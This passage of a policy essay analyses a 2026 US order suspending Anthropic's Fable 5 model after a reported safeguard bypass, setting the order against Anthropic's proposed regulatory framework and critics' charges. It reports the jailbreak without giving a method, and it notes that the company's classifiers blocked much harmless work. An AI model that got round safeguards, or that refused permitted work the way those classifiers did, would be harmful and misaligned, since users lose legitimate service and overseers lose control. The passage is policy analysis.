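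The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Amodei added that this power had to be limited to those four risks and that there had to be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

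The same day, Anthropic (2026) published a longer proposal, its Advanced AI Framework. The framework was more tentative than the essay about blocking models. It offered lawmakers a range of options and suggested that they could begin with a lighter approach. Its rules would apply to companies, including Anthropic, that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

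They were also stricter than those OpenAI, its main rival, had proposed eight days earlier. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic also took a political risk. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Anthropic asked it not to do so without passing a "rigorous" federal law (Rozen, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

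### The order measured against the essay

The table compares the June 12 order with Amodei's conditions. The middle column adds details from the framework, some of which are options rather than firm demands.

| Condition | What it would have involved | The June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four risks | A danger from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | Met, because officials were worried about hacking |
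| Third-party assessment | A qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer and enough time and access | Uncertain, because the government has not published its evaluation |
| Protection against favoritism | The same standard for all models with equivalent abilities | Not met, because no published standard existed |
| Protection against arbitrary decisions | Action only on defined violations, with quick review by a court | Not met, because a private letter imposed the controls with no end date |

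Amazon could not have served as the third party because it was a major investor in Anthropic, and the framework rules out evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. The NSA or CAISI might have qualified, since Amodei accepted that a government agency could do the testing. Whether the order met this condition depends on how much testing either agency had done before Lutnick sent the letter. If the NSA had reproduced the bypass and shown that it gave access to dangerous abilities, the order met the condition, and the government could still demonstrate that by publishing a summary.

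Amodei had asked for measures to protect against favoritism, and the order fell short of that request even if nobody in the White House acted from spite. A published test that applied to every developer would have been such a measure, but officials had only an unwritten threshold, the level of Mythos. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called Lutnick's action "a standardless export letter". The request to OpenAI came too late to reassure Anthropic on June 12.

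The last condition is more complicated, because Anthropic had failed to write a clear standard for itself and could hardly demand one from Commerce. In explaining its February changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had come close to a threshold, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Amodei also warned in his essay that a rigid list of safety requirements would probably waste effort on minor things and miss some of the biggest risks.

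The framework offers lawmakers several procedural answers to this, which they could combine. One would let an agency stop a release only by going to court. Another would require a defined violation rather than the agency's own assessment of risk, such as missing reports or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The second option would make the agency's power quite narrow, especially if developers chose their own evaluators. The framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

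But the framework would let the agency act before going to court if a catastrophe seemed imminent, which weakens any claim that the June 12 order was wrong simply because it was fast. The agency could impose a temporary remedy, which would end after a set period unless a judge upheld it. Under that model, Lutnick could have acted on Friday evening but would have had to defend the decision to a judge soon afterward.

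### Whether Anthropic put its product first

Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. According to Tom's Hardware, he called this inconsistent for a safety-first company that, he said, had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Amodei's request in his essay was milder. He compared today's frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and reserved the comparison with nuclear materials for more powerful systems that might come later. But he also wrote that Mythos-class models posed serious risks to national security, so Sacks was right about the substance of the warning.

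The best evidence for Sacks is that Anthropic said on June 2 that it lacked adequate safeguards, yet was selling the product by June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on June 12, makes this more puzzling. It describes thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so some version of them must have existed on June 2. Either the June 2 post was out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company considered the safeguards inadequate and changed its mind within a week. Anthropic does not appear to have said which.

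The commercial motive is clear enough. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes its representative as saying on launch day that the company had wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could". The apology over hidden limits confirms that the hurry affected at least one safeguard.

Other choices that week cost Anthropic money. It kept customer data for 30 days to catch attackers, a policy it said carried "real costs" with customers. Its classifiers blocked so much harmless work that many users complained. A company that cared only about sales would have relaxed both measures.

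Sacks's charge is therefore fairly strong about June 9 and much weaker about June 12. Anthropic chose the launch date, and nothing outside the company stopped it from waiting another month to test the safeguards. The public evidence suggests that leaving Fable 5 online for a few more days after June 12 would not have endangered anyone, since weaker models could do what Amazon had shown, though unpublished evidence might change that.

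### Anthropic's appeal to a fair process

Anthropic answered that it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the order did not follow such a process. The essay and the framework had set out much the same conditions two days earlier, before anyone at Anthropic is known to have expected an export-control letter about Fable 5.

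A company can support a regulator and still contest some of its decisions, as when a drug company that believes in the Food and Drug Administration challenges a recall. One of the framework's options would let developers challenge remedies in court.

Amodei's own argument weakens this reply, though. Anthropic asked for a *statutory* process, and in June no such statute existed. Amodei had just written that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in that time. If he was right, officials facing a real emergency could not wait for the law he wanted and would have to use their existing powers, which were bound to fit the situation badly.

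Anthropic also objected to the substance of the order. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It would presumably have said the same to a regulator that had followed every rule in the framework. The position is respectable, but it concerns how much risk to accept, a question that a fair procedure would not have settled.

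Since June the company has also worked within arrangements that do not meet its own test. Its June 30 commitments to Lutnick came out of private talks and depend on his power to bring back the controls. It commented on a draft of the August framework, which the White House has kept secret. Anthropic had little choice if it wanted to keep selling its models, but it has not publicly objected to these arrangements as it did to the order. The obvious difference is that the arrangements let it stay in business. It still says that the rules should become law.

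### Whether the warnings invited the order

Other critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer, who opposed the order, agreed in part, writing that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting far-reaching controls. Just Security quoted both.

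This explanation has some force. Officials used Mythos as their threshold for intervention, and much of what the public knew about the danger came from Anthropic. In April the company had warned that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". By June Amodei was writing that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become strategically important. A report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model of that class would alarm officials who believed him.

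The flaws that Glasswing's partners found support the warnings, which LeCun's phrase implies were false. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials would have worried whatever Amodei wrote. If the warnings were accurate, withholding them would have been worse than giving them.

A stronger version of the criticism accepts that the models are dangerous. Anthropic said in April that a model of this class was too risky to release without new safeguards, and in June it sold one to the public because it had added them. Its case for selling Fable 5 rested entirely on those safeguards, so it could not expect officials to treat a report of a bypass as routine. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks would happen and that it had other defenses. But a company that sells a product on those terms has a greater responsibility to show people outside the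 company quickly that any particular bypass is harmless.

None of this means the order was sound. Thierer faulted Anthropic for encouraging controls but still considered the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI.

### What consistency required on June 12

Anthropic's written commitments did not require it to take Fable 5 down when officials called that Friday. Its scaling policy did not cover hacking. The policy's promises to delay applied only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines using a threshold for automating AI research. In April, it had concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach that threshold. According to Anthropic, the government had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

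Anthropic also had a principled reason to resist. In his essay, Amodei warned that AI might soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and called for checks on both. If Anthropic had withdrawn two products because an official demanded it by phone without giving details, it would have helped create an informal, unchecked veto that officials could have used on any company, for any reason.

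On the other hand, the framework allows temporary action against an imminent catastrophe before anyone has proved the danger. A company that wants the government to have that power should be willing to take similar action voluntarily when officials report a national security threat that it can't yet rule out. To be most consistent with its own proposals, Anthropic would have offered to pause Fable 5 briefly on three conditions: a written or classified explanation, a fixed time limit of perhaps three days, and a test by CAISI of whether the bypass gave access to abilities that other models lacked. It could have left Mythos 5 with the partners it had already vetted, since the jailbreak had little relevance to them.

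Anthropic could also have taken a more limited step by widening its classifiers for a few days so that requests to read a codebase and fix its flaws went to Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed programmers, but most other users could have kept the model.

Officials might have refused either offer, since Lutnick reportedly wanted the models offline for everyone. But one source familiar with the government's thinking believed that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. A three-day pause would have been much less disruptive than what followed, since Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks.

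The two sides still dispute what Anthropic offered that afternoon. Anthropic's side says it tried to identify the threat and fix it, which would have been close to what its own proposals implied, except for the missing temporary pause. The government's side says Anthropic refused to do anything. In that case, Anthropic would have been asking for more deference to its own judgment than its framework would give any developer. Notes or recordings of the calls would settle this, but neither side has released any.

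### The autumn calls for binding rules

Anthropic has since asked for stronger rules, which counts against the idea that it wanted regulation only until regulation affected it. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he outlined a law that would go further than the June proposal by covering the training of models as well as their release. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In June he had criticized Anthropic for not putting safety first. The two criticisms can both be true if the rules would hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic, but Anthropic would also have to obey them.

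Critics with very different views have also attacked the company. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on November 18, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision on pausing. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. Their complaint about February is well founded, because Anthropic gave up a promise that many people had relied on. That decision also strengthens the case for a law, as Williams and Freund had argued in the spring, because if no company can reasonably pause alone, Anthropic should, by its own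 reasoning, push for rules that would make every company pause.
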